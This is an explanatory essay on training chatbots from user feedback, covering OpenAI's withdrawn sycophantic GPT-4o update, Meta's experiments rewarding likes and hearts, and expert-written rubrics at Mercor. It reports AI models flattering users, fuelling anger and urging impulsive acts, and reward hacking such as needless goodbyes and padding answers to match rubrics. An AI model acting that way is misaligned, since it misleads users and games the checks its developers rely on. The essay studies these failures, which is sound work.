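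This plausibly explains part of what Liu and colleagues found, since their reward model's outputs changed so much once it was given the complaint. But it doesn't make praise from jailbreakers any more trustworthy. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues turned to real conversations, they first removed complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. An AI model classified just 47.9% of the complaints as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

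On those that remained, feedback raised the share of problems the large model fixed from 70% to 89%, and the small model's share from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain than the ones for planted errors, because the AI judge often disagreed with a person about whether the model had dealt with a real complaint.

Even clear and honest feedback can be wrong if the user can't see the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models attempt 30 tasks a day and train each night on the attempts a judge accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the reactions of simulated users. In an online shopping test, an early version of this judge mistook polite thanks for success, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed.

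A later version of the judge could tell politeness from approval. But in a customer service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the chatbot had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the chatbot had failed and the customer had thanked it. A form with eight preset reasons would not have helped those customers, because they did not know anything had gone wrong.

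## Likes as a training reward at OpenAI and Meta

People enjoy being agreed with, so a model trained on their likes may learn to agree too readily. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic chatbot might praise a hopeless business plan, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects. A kind answer that still points out the plan's flaws isn't sycophantic.

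In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Meta has since described its own attempts to train chatbots on likes in more detail than OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each one, its researchers tried out many small adjustments separately, combined them into a single model, and checked that model before release. The April candidate did well on most of the checks:

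| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests of skills and behaviour, run without users | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Staff who chatted with the model | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but most concerned deliberate misuse of the model, whereas sycophancy mainly harms ordinary users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this research part of its release process.

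The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good test results and contented users. It went ahead with the release, which began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see a problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28 they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

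According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### What OpenAI said about the cause

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

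OpenAI gave more detail in a second statement on May 2. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

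OpenAI's claim is weaker than saying that the like button made ChatGPT sycophantic. The company called its assessment early, reported no experiment that removed only the reward for likes, and didn't publish how much weight it gave each reward signal.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one. Adding a reward for likes takes 0.4 points off that lead, and an unrelated change, such as new training data, takes off 0.2. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting, is 0.1, full training has these results:

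| Changes made | Honest answer's lead | Share of honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 99% |
| Unrelated change only | 0.3 | 95% |
| Reward for likes only | 0.1 | 73% |
| Both | −0.1 | 27% |

The model still usually gives the honest answer with either change alone, but it usually flatters with both. No single figure describes how much of the damage the likes caused, because adding them lowers the share of honest answers by 26 percentage points without the unrelated change and by 68 points with it.

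It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of the clicks was. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was surprised that the company had collected them for a couple of years and was apparently only now using them in this way. But OpenAI's first statement described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. The new step may have been to give the clicks their own reward signal.

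### Why the user trial missed the problem

OpenAI judged the trial partly by likes and dislikes, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If flattery earns likes, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial.

Suppose users normally like 90% of the answers they rate. An update flatters them more, which raises that share by 4 points, and gives worse advice, which lowers it by only 1 point because few people notice. A trial of the update would show a rise to 93%. Recruiting more users would not correct the bias, because it is systematic.

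The trial also measured which of two answers people preferred and how much they used the chatbot, but these measures have a similar weakness. People may prefer the answer that agrees with them. Usage falls only after people notice the problem and lose patience, and users who enjoy the encouragement may chat more until then. OpenAI acknowledged that its trials lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

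The staff testers had a better chance of noticing the sycophancy because they compared the model with OpenAI's idea of good behaviour. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. But their impressions were vague, and OpenAI had no measurement to support them.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment Meta ran to isolate the effect of likes. Meta trained several models for its assistant, Meta AI, that differed only in how much likes counted. Users like an answer by attaching a heart to it.

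Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand. The researchers collected a million answers, oversampling so that a tenth of them had hearts, and trained a model to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

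| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Such scores have no natural zero, so the percentages are a poor measure of the size of the decline, but the score clearly fell as the weight on hearts increased. The safety score also fell. The third version would have been the clear winner in a trial that counted only hearts.

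The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The models trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish.

The assistant's tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues did not test whether the assistant had become more willing to agree with a user's mistakes, so the experiment is evidence about the side effects of rewarding likes but only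 indirect evidence about sycophancy.

They concluded that the weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. Less than a year later, another team at Meta was more sceptical.

### Predicted likes for Meta's AI characters

Meta's March 2026 report covers 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters. Nie and colleagues had tested how well reward models handle disagreement in an experiment with three annotators. They also trained models to predict whether users would respond to a reply with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart, a written comment, or another message within ten minutes.

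Each of these user-signal models was a classifier that predicted the probability of one reaction from the character's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest reply. Its training data recorded whether real users had reacted that way. KTO, by contrast, trains the chatbot directly on the labels. Most of the classifiers were small versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

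The main reward still came from a model trained on annotators' comparisons, because users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. But the predicted rates of thumbs-up and of continuing the conversation looked promising. In a small study, they largely matched the main reward model's ranking of the versions. They also tended to rise from version 7 to version 12.

Version 12, however, was Meta's most notable failure with users. Meta tested each new version against the previous one for a week and measured engagement by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all). Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. With version 12, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

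On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, above the usual win rate of 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%.

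The report is less clear about whether predicted likes caused the failure. It attributes the failure to the reward model but never states outright that Meta trained version 12 on the user-signal models. Yet it later gives "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason for not training on them directly, which suggests that they played some part. Heavy use of emojis may also have contributed, although version 11 used many too and users engaged with it more.

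Style can also drift in ways the reward doesn't encourage. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from replies before scoring them, so using more couldn't raise the chatbot's score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages. Developers therefore can't assume that likes are the cause when a chatbot grows more effusive.

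### Four distortions in the likes

Nie and colleagues found four reasons why predicted likes make a poor target for reinforcement learning.

**Users seldom like a clarifying question.** Someone who asks for a party plan may leave the reply "How old is the child?" unrated and give a thumbs-up to the plan that follows. The classifier learns to score long answers higher than clarifying questions. Meta's training made this worse because it rewarded each reply separately. Suppose a question gets a like 1% of the time, a plan written without asking 5%, and a plan based on the user's answer 10%. Asking first gets more likes over the whole conversation, but a system that scores only the next reply will favour the plan written without asking.

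Likes cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common. The classifier therefore attributes the user's satisfaction with the whole conversation to those closing phrases. Nie and colleagues say this reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. In Han and colleagues' experiment, training on likes led the chatbot to add needless goodbyes.

**The ratio of likes to dislikes depends on the topic.** Suppose 90% of the clicks in romantic role-play and 50% of those in image generation are likes, and each topic supplies half the data. A classifier given only the topic, and not the reply, can predict 70% of the clicks correctly.

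A user's mood can carry over from earlier messages, so someone who has just written "this is brilliant" is likely to approve of the next reply as well. The classifier can learn to detect that mood and give too little weight to the reply it is supposed to assess.

The preferences for long answers and farewells are the more direct danger, because they change which of two replies to the same message scores higher. Topic and mood are mostly the same for every reply to a message, so they largely cancel out when training compares replies. But they can make a classifier look more accurate than it is and, if a developer keeps only high-scoring replies, affect which conversations end up in the training data.

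### Ranking replies instead of rewarding them

Meta kept two of the predictions, for a thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, but in a smaller role. They now help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model writes several replies to a real user's message, Meta ranks them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The later reinforcement learning relies on the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

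Ranking limits the damage from errors in the scores because it can only choose among replies that the model already writes. If it picks the best of four, no reply can become more than four times as likely. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the model many times, and each round builds on the replies that earlier rounds encouraged, so a small error in the scores can grow.

Ranking is safe only if the developer doesn't repeat it too often. Suppose 0.72% of replies contain "bye" and such a reply always ranks first. Picking the best of four raises the share to 2.8%. If the model learns to match that share and the developer repeats the process, it rises to 11%, then 37%, then 84%. Han and colleagues' method repeatedly chose the best of four answers, and it did produce needless goodbyes. For its AI characters, Meta rebuilds the set of chosen replies once for each version, using recent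 conversations, and predicted likes are only one of the scores it uses.

The two remaining predictions may also partly correct each other's errors, since a goodbye attracts likes but ends the conversation. Neither is a reliable sign of quality, though. For example, people also write another message when the last reply was wrong.

### How likes lost their connection to quality

Likes were a reasonable sign of quality at both companies as long as nobody trained a model to earn them. OpenAI found them often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. At Meta, Han and colleagues compared ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained directly for hearts. The predictions closely matched the changes in how often users really gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. New users who gave more of their first day's answers a heart were also more likely to be active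 in their second week. (This doesn't mean that earning more hearts makes people stay, since satisfied users probably do both.)

An assistant that isn't trained to earn likes may get more of them mostly by being more useful. Training changes this because the model can find ways to earn likes that have little to do with better answers. For example, saying goodbye may be an easier way to get hearts than being more useful.

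This can happen even if the predictions stay accurate. In Han and colleagues' experiment, users gave more hearts to the assistants trained to earn them, but helpfulness scores fell. The GPT-4o update seems to have failed in the same way, since users in the trial liked a model that OpenAI later judged to be worse. With version 12 of Meta's characters, the scores stopped predicting how users would respond. Better predictions might have prevented the failure at Meta, but they would not have helped OpenAI.

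Meta's report is limited as evidence about sycophancy because Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement and count a version as successful if people use it more. A character that flattered users and kept them talking could pass that test. The researchers noticed version 12 because engagement fell, so they might not have noticed a version that was bad for users but popular with them.

Their other main checks covered problems such as needless refusals, preachy replies and failures to follow instructions, but not whether a character agreed with false or harmful claims. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which Meta counted as an improvement. It may well be one for a character meant to entertain, but the figures don't show whether the encouragement was helpful.

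### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its two statements, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions.
- It would let some volunteers try certain models before release.
- It would change how it uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.
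- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. (It had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle.)

The promise about testers deals most directly with what went wrong, because OpenAI overruled a warning in April 2025. But outsiders can't easily check whether the company now acts on such warnings, since a release it blocks may never become public. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop using likes as a reward.

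Another of OpenAI's commitments was to explore more democratic ways of shaping ChatGPT's behaviour, and later in 2025 it held its public survey on the Model Spec. It also promised better tests of whether its models follow that document. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that overall compliance has improved since GPT-4o, with later GPT-5 models scoring in the mid-to-high 80s. It expected some improvement anyway, because the Model Spec had changed since it trained the older models. The overall score also doesn't measure sycophancy separately.

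OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision removed much of the detailed style guidance. Because memory had sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, it is also relevant that the revision added advice on using memories and earlier conversations to work out what someone wants.

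According to one passage on the mistake behind the withdrawn update, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. The model should instead consider how the user might react after learning relevant information or thinking more. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, it can mention that they might regret sending it. But it should not decide privately what the person "really" wants, because that would replace their judgement with its own.

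This describes the difficulty well. A chatbot that avoids sycophancy by overriding its users has a different fault, and a developer can't tell from likes how to balance the two. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. He finds the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The version in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy, so better wording will help only if OpenAI's training rewards and release tests reflect it.

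### Sycophancy in current models

Recent measurements don't show sycophancy disappearing. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models, with a higher score meaning more sycophancy:

| Generation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 |

The rise with Gemini 2.5 was too large to be due to chance, but it was modest on average and concentrated in particular models and kinds of question. Gemini 3.0 did about as well as Gemini 2.0.

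A simple test for sycophancy is to dispute a model's correct answer and count how often it gives in, but a model may also change its answer for other reasons, including chance. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, pairs each replayed conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line. Any consistent difference in the replies must then come from what the user said.

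Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies for sycophancy. For each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, they wrote two opening messages, from users leaning opposite ways. They sent all 60 messages to the models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the paper's main experiment, which gave users 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it.

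In that experiment, 1,500 people made such decisions with or without a chatbot's help. The sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful information. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this effect shrank, but people still didn't end up further apart than those without one. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

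The participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. This is evidence that user feedback doesn't always reward more flattery. But this version was far more sycophantic than the models on the market, and a smaller increase might still have pleased people. The participants also rated the chatbot after making a decision, when they had more reason to care whether its advice was good, whereas users can click thumbs-up without considering that.

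The experiment also doesn't show that the GPT-4o update was harmless, because it tested economic decisions, which are very different from the personal and emotional conversations that worried OpenAI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount the flattery they are used to, so flattery misleads them mainly when it exceeds what they expect. ChatGPT's users had no time to adjust in April 2025, because it became more flattering within two days and nobody had told them.

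## Professionals paid to write marking criteria

Preference comparisons and likes don't record why someone approved of an answer. AI companies now pay lawyers, doctors, scientists and writers to specify in advance what a good answer to a question needs, in a rubric that an AI judge can use to mark any answer to it. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing the bar exam for human lawyers.

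AI companies turned to professionals because earlier training had disappointed them, according to Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. Chatbots trained on grades from large numbers of annotators had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because a program can check whether code works. AI companies have since collectively paid professionals billions of dollars to write similarly exacting tests for other kinds of work.

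### Mercor's workforce and pay

Mercor is the best-known company in this market and supplied two of the three contractors who spoke to Cox about chatbot use. Its founders started it in 2023, when they were 19, to match overseas engineers with technology companies. They moved into training data because AI developers kept asking them for professionals. By late 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

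Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026), 80% of its contractors are in the United States. Pay varies enormously:

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Bilingual experts (Mercor, January 2026) | From $10 |
| Tagging Instagram videos (Mercor, late 2025) | $21, later $16 |
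| Software engineers (October 2026) | Up to $120 |
| Finance experts (Mercor, January 2026) | Up to $150 |
| Condensed matter physicists (October 2026) | $170 |
| Civil rights attorneys (October 2026) | Up to $400 |

The October figures are rates advertised by recruiters, and they may not all be for Mercor projects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) takes them from a Bloomberg report. PYMNTS also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the platform researchers used for several of the crowdwork studies.

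Mercor gives its average rate as $86 an hour. In August 2026, Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the average rate. So either most contractors work far less than full time, or many earn much less than $86 an hour.

Short hours suit some of them. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a children's hospital doctor in San Francisco who does ten hours of this work a week. But many of the workers Dzieza interviewed had lost other work, in some cases to AI, and depended on these projects to pay their rent.

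### Interviews, monitoring and sudden endings

Applicants start with an AI-run video interview about their field, which Mercor's staff then review. Katya, a former journalist who spoke to Dzieza under a pseudonym, found that the questions seemed to draw on her CV. She also had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software. This is more vetting than Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" apparently went through, but an interview is a better test of subject knowledge than of the ability to write good marking criteria.

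On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists defining those answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Some Mercor projects are more elaborate. For example, teams of bankers or consultants role-play a department of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents. A second team uses the documents to write problems that the AI model can't solve, along with rubrics for them.

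Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she joined and cancelled it a few days later. A later project paid her $8 an hour less for harder work in the same time. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), a screenwriter's account of such work, describes 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. In one three-month period, seven projects hired the screenwriter and then dropped her, usually without a message.

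The largest case Dzieza describes involved about 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos for Meta. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that existing workers in those states could continue at the new rate if they wished.

Mercor told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Mercor also says it gives as much notice as possible when projects change, Fowler reports in an extract on Longreads. The AI companies cause part of the instability, because a developer may order a batch of chemistry data, test its effect on a model, and then ask for something different or stop. Vendors also keep far more people waiting than they need, because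 independent contractors cost them nothing between tasks.

Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, tracks working time to the second. If it classes some of that time as unproductive, the worker may not get paid for it. Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. But one retail expert, whose time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, switched Insightful off and asked two chatbots how to write a question that they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

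Other workers switched off the software to finish tasks unpaid without appearing to exceed the limit. A manager who saw only the recorded hours might conclude that the limit was realistic. These professionals can earn many times what Sama's Kenyan labellers did, but deadlines and insecurity can still damage their work.

By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions accusing Mercor of misclassifying them as independent contractors. In April, Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that at least seven more suits had followed a security breach. The breach had allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor said it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

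Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach that may have revealed how leading AI companies train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In July, however, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. Investors evidently expect demand for professional judgement to last.

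### How a rubric becomes a reward

An expert writes a list of criteria for one question and gives each a weight. For every answer the chatbot writes, an AI judge decides which criteria it meets. The score is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The lower sum includes only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every good criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1.

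Suppose a parent asks what to give a four-year-old with a fever. An invented rubric with four criteria might produce these marks:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen at the dose on the label | +5 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +3 | Met | Met |
| Advises giving the child plenty to drink | +2 | Met | Not met |
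| Suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children | −8 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |

Answer A is more complete, and a parent who doesn't know about aspirin might well give it a thumbs-up. A parent who did know might click thumbs-down, but the developer would not learn that aspirin was the reason. Four yes-or-no marks can carry up to 4 bits of information, compared with at most 1 for a click, and they show the developer where the answer went wrong.

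However, training uses only the total score. An answer that recommended nothing except drinks would also score 0.2, so the chatbot can't learn from a single score that it should remove the aspirin. It learns this by writing many answers to the same question, because those without aspirin score higher. The rubric's main advantage over clicks is that its score depends on what an expert considers important rather than what the user happened to notice.

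The weights matter too. If the penalty for aspirin were 2 points instead of 8, Answer A would also score 0.8. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, points for one criterion can likewise make up for points lost on another. The Chinese medical test described in *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to answers that meet too few of them. This stops an answer from earning credit for a few easy points, but an answer with a single dangerous suggestion could still receive it.

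### Using an expert once

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommend writing each criterion so that the judge needs no specialist knowledge. For example, a physician who knows that aspirin is dangerous for children can write a criterion that only requires the judge to notice whether the answer suggests aspirin. The physician writes the criteria before the chatbot writes its answers, and so doesn't have to read each answer under a deadline.

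This saves money only if the developer reuses the rubric often enough. If an expert takes three hours to write a rubric but five minutes to mark an answer, the rubric becomes cheaper than expert marking after 36 answers. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each prompt, so at those speeds a rubric would pay for itself the third time training reached its prompt. But writing rubrics for 20,000 prompts, at three hours each and Mercor's average rate, would cost over $5 million.

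### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how much expert work a large set of rubrics takes. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. They wrote 48,562 criteria in total, or about 185 per physician. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the user to a doctor when necessary.

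*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, notes that most of HealthBench's conversations are synthetic. It also describes a HealthBench subset that uses 34 general criteria, each validated by several physicians, to assess critical behaviour such as referring emergencies. Having several physicians validate every criterion for every conversation would be far more expensive.

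OpenAI designed HealthBench to test models. Gunjal and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, a seller of training data, used part of it to train one. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on another 1,000. They compared several ways of using experts' knowledge:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
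| AI judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI judge uses an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| AI judge uses a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI judge uses an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

(A reference answer is one that an expert or a stronger model has written as an example of a good answer.)

All the rubrics did better than a judge without a rubric or a reference answer. The table shows a difference of only 0.3 points between the weakest rubric method and the judge with a reference answer, which is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that the rubric method "significantly surpasses" that judge. The good results came from rubrics that drew on human expertise, either directly or through the answer they were based on.

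The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics an AI model derived from a reference answer. A company might therefore make better use of an expert's time by asking the expert for a good answer and having a model write the rubric. But the experiment used a small model. A stronger one may already meet the obvious criteria and need the finer ones that only a specialist would think of.

In a larger experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used AI-written rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Compared with a judge that simply gave marks out of 10, rubrics produced relative gains (not percentage points) of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure may overstate the benefit, because the same AI model served as judge in training and in the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence,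 because those questions have an answer key.

The researchers also tested the judges. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made worse versions of them, and had AI judges of different sizes score both. With a rubric, every judge identified the better answer more often, and the small judges improved most. This is encouraging for developers who want cheap judges, but deliberately damaged answers may be easier to spot than a chatbot's own mistakes.

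Later research has combined rubrics with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either reward alone. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use rubrics and experts' feedback to train AI agents.

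### What experts leave off the list

A judge that marks only the listed criteria misses any fault they don't cover. If an answer to the worried parent met the first three criteria but also recommended an ice bath, it would score a perfect 1, although ice baths are bad for a feverish child. A physician comparing whole answers would probably notice the bad advice, but one writing a rubric has to foresee it.

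Marking criteria work better when they cover more than the essentials. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the criteria marked as essential, the HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. But removing the penalties made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. The penalties may have been useless because an AI model wrote them. The researchers point out that predicting a chatbot's most common or dangerous mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

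AI-written rubrics can also copy mistakes from the question. One prompt in the science dataset asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The rubric repeats the word and gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A chemist would probably have corrected the question before writing the rubric.

Other omissions are harder to avoid. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fortune that the real opportunity was to teach models "judgment, nuance, and taste". These qualities are hard to put into words, and Lin and colleagues' experts may have struggled to do so. A screenwriter can list what a scene must contain, but a chatbot's scene that includes everything on the list may still be dull.

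A developer can partly get around this by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. The judge could then mark an answer down for recommending an ice bath even if the rubric didn't mention ice baths. But the developer can no longer see exactly how an answer earned its mark, and the judge's own biases, such as the lean towards crowdworkers' preferences that Jha measured, have more influence.

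### How a model can exploit a rubric

The judge also makes mistakes in applying the criteria. Suppose it wrongly credits an answer with a missing criterion 5% of the time. Among 16 answers that all lack it, the chance that at least one gets undeserved credit is

$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 56\%.$$

Random errors like this largely cancel out, but consistent ones do not. If the judge always accepts "see a doctor if you are worried" as a list of warning signs, answers with that sentence will keep scoring 3 points more than they deserve, and training will make the sentence more common. This is reward hacking, like the needless goodbyes that Meta's assistant learned from hearts.

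A chatbot could exploit the criteria even if the judge applied them perfectly. None of the four criteria discourages length, so a chatbot could mention every drug, symptom and precaution it knows to increase its chances of matching something on the list. A penalty for irrelevant advice would help, but the chatbot may then find another gap. Developers therefore need to compare rubric scores with experts' opinions of whole answers during training, as Meta's experience with version 12 of its characters also suggests. These comparisons take up some of the expert time that the rubrics were meant to save.

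### Models that outgrow the expert

A rubric stops being useful once the chatbot reliably meets every criterion. If all 16 answers to a prompt score 1, the scores provide no basis for favouring one over another in training. This helps explain why Mercor's clients sometimes want rubrics only for questions that their models get wrong, which workers call "stumpers".

Finding such questions gets harder as models improve. One linguist told Dzieza that he had submitted three or four rubrics a week for much of 2025. Late that year the model began to find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to manage one a week. The project ended, and by March 2026 he had been out of work for five months.

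He needed questions that he could answer and the model couldn't. Few were left, but that doesn't mean the model knew more linguistics than he did. The problem becomes more serious when an expert can't assess the model's answers. An expert can list the features of a good answer to a familiar problem, but an original solution may have none of them and still be right.

### Automatic checks

Developers can avoid part of this problem with verifiable rewards, which amount to a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. No annotator has to judge the answer, and the check stays valid even when the model is better at the task than the person who set the task.

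A simple right-or-wrong reward covers only what the test measures. As *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* notes, it ignores the quality of the reasoning, so a chatbot can earn full marks for a correct result reached by a bad argument. Some researchers have therefore added rubrics that penalise false steps in mathematics. Poor tests can also mislead, as the two easy ones did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

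Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such test. A program can check whether a contract contains a particular clause, but not whether the clause is a good idea for the client.

### Constitutional AI

AI feedback can cover those open-ended questions without a separate rubric for each. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, such as a preference for the less harmful of two answers. The training then has two stages:

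1. The chatbot answers a prompt, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the rewritten answers.
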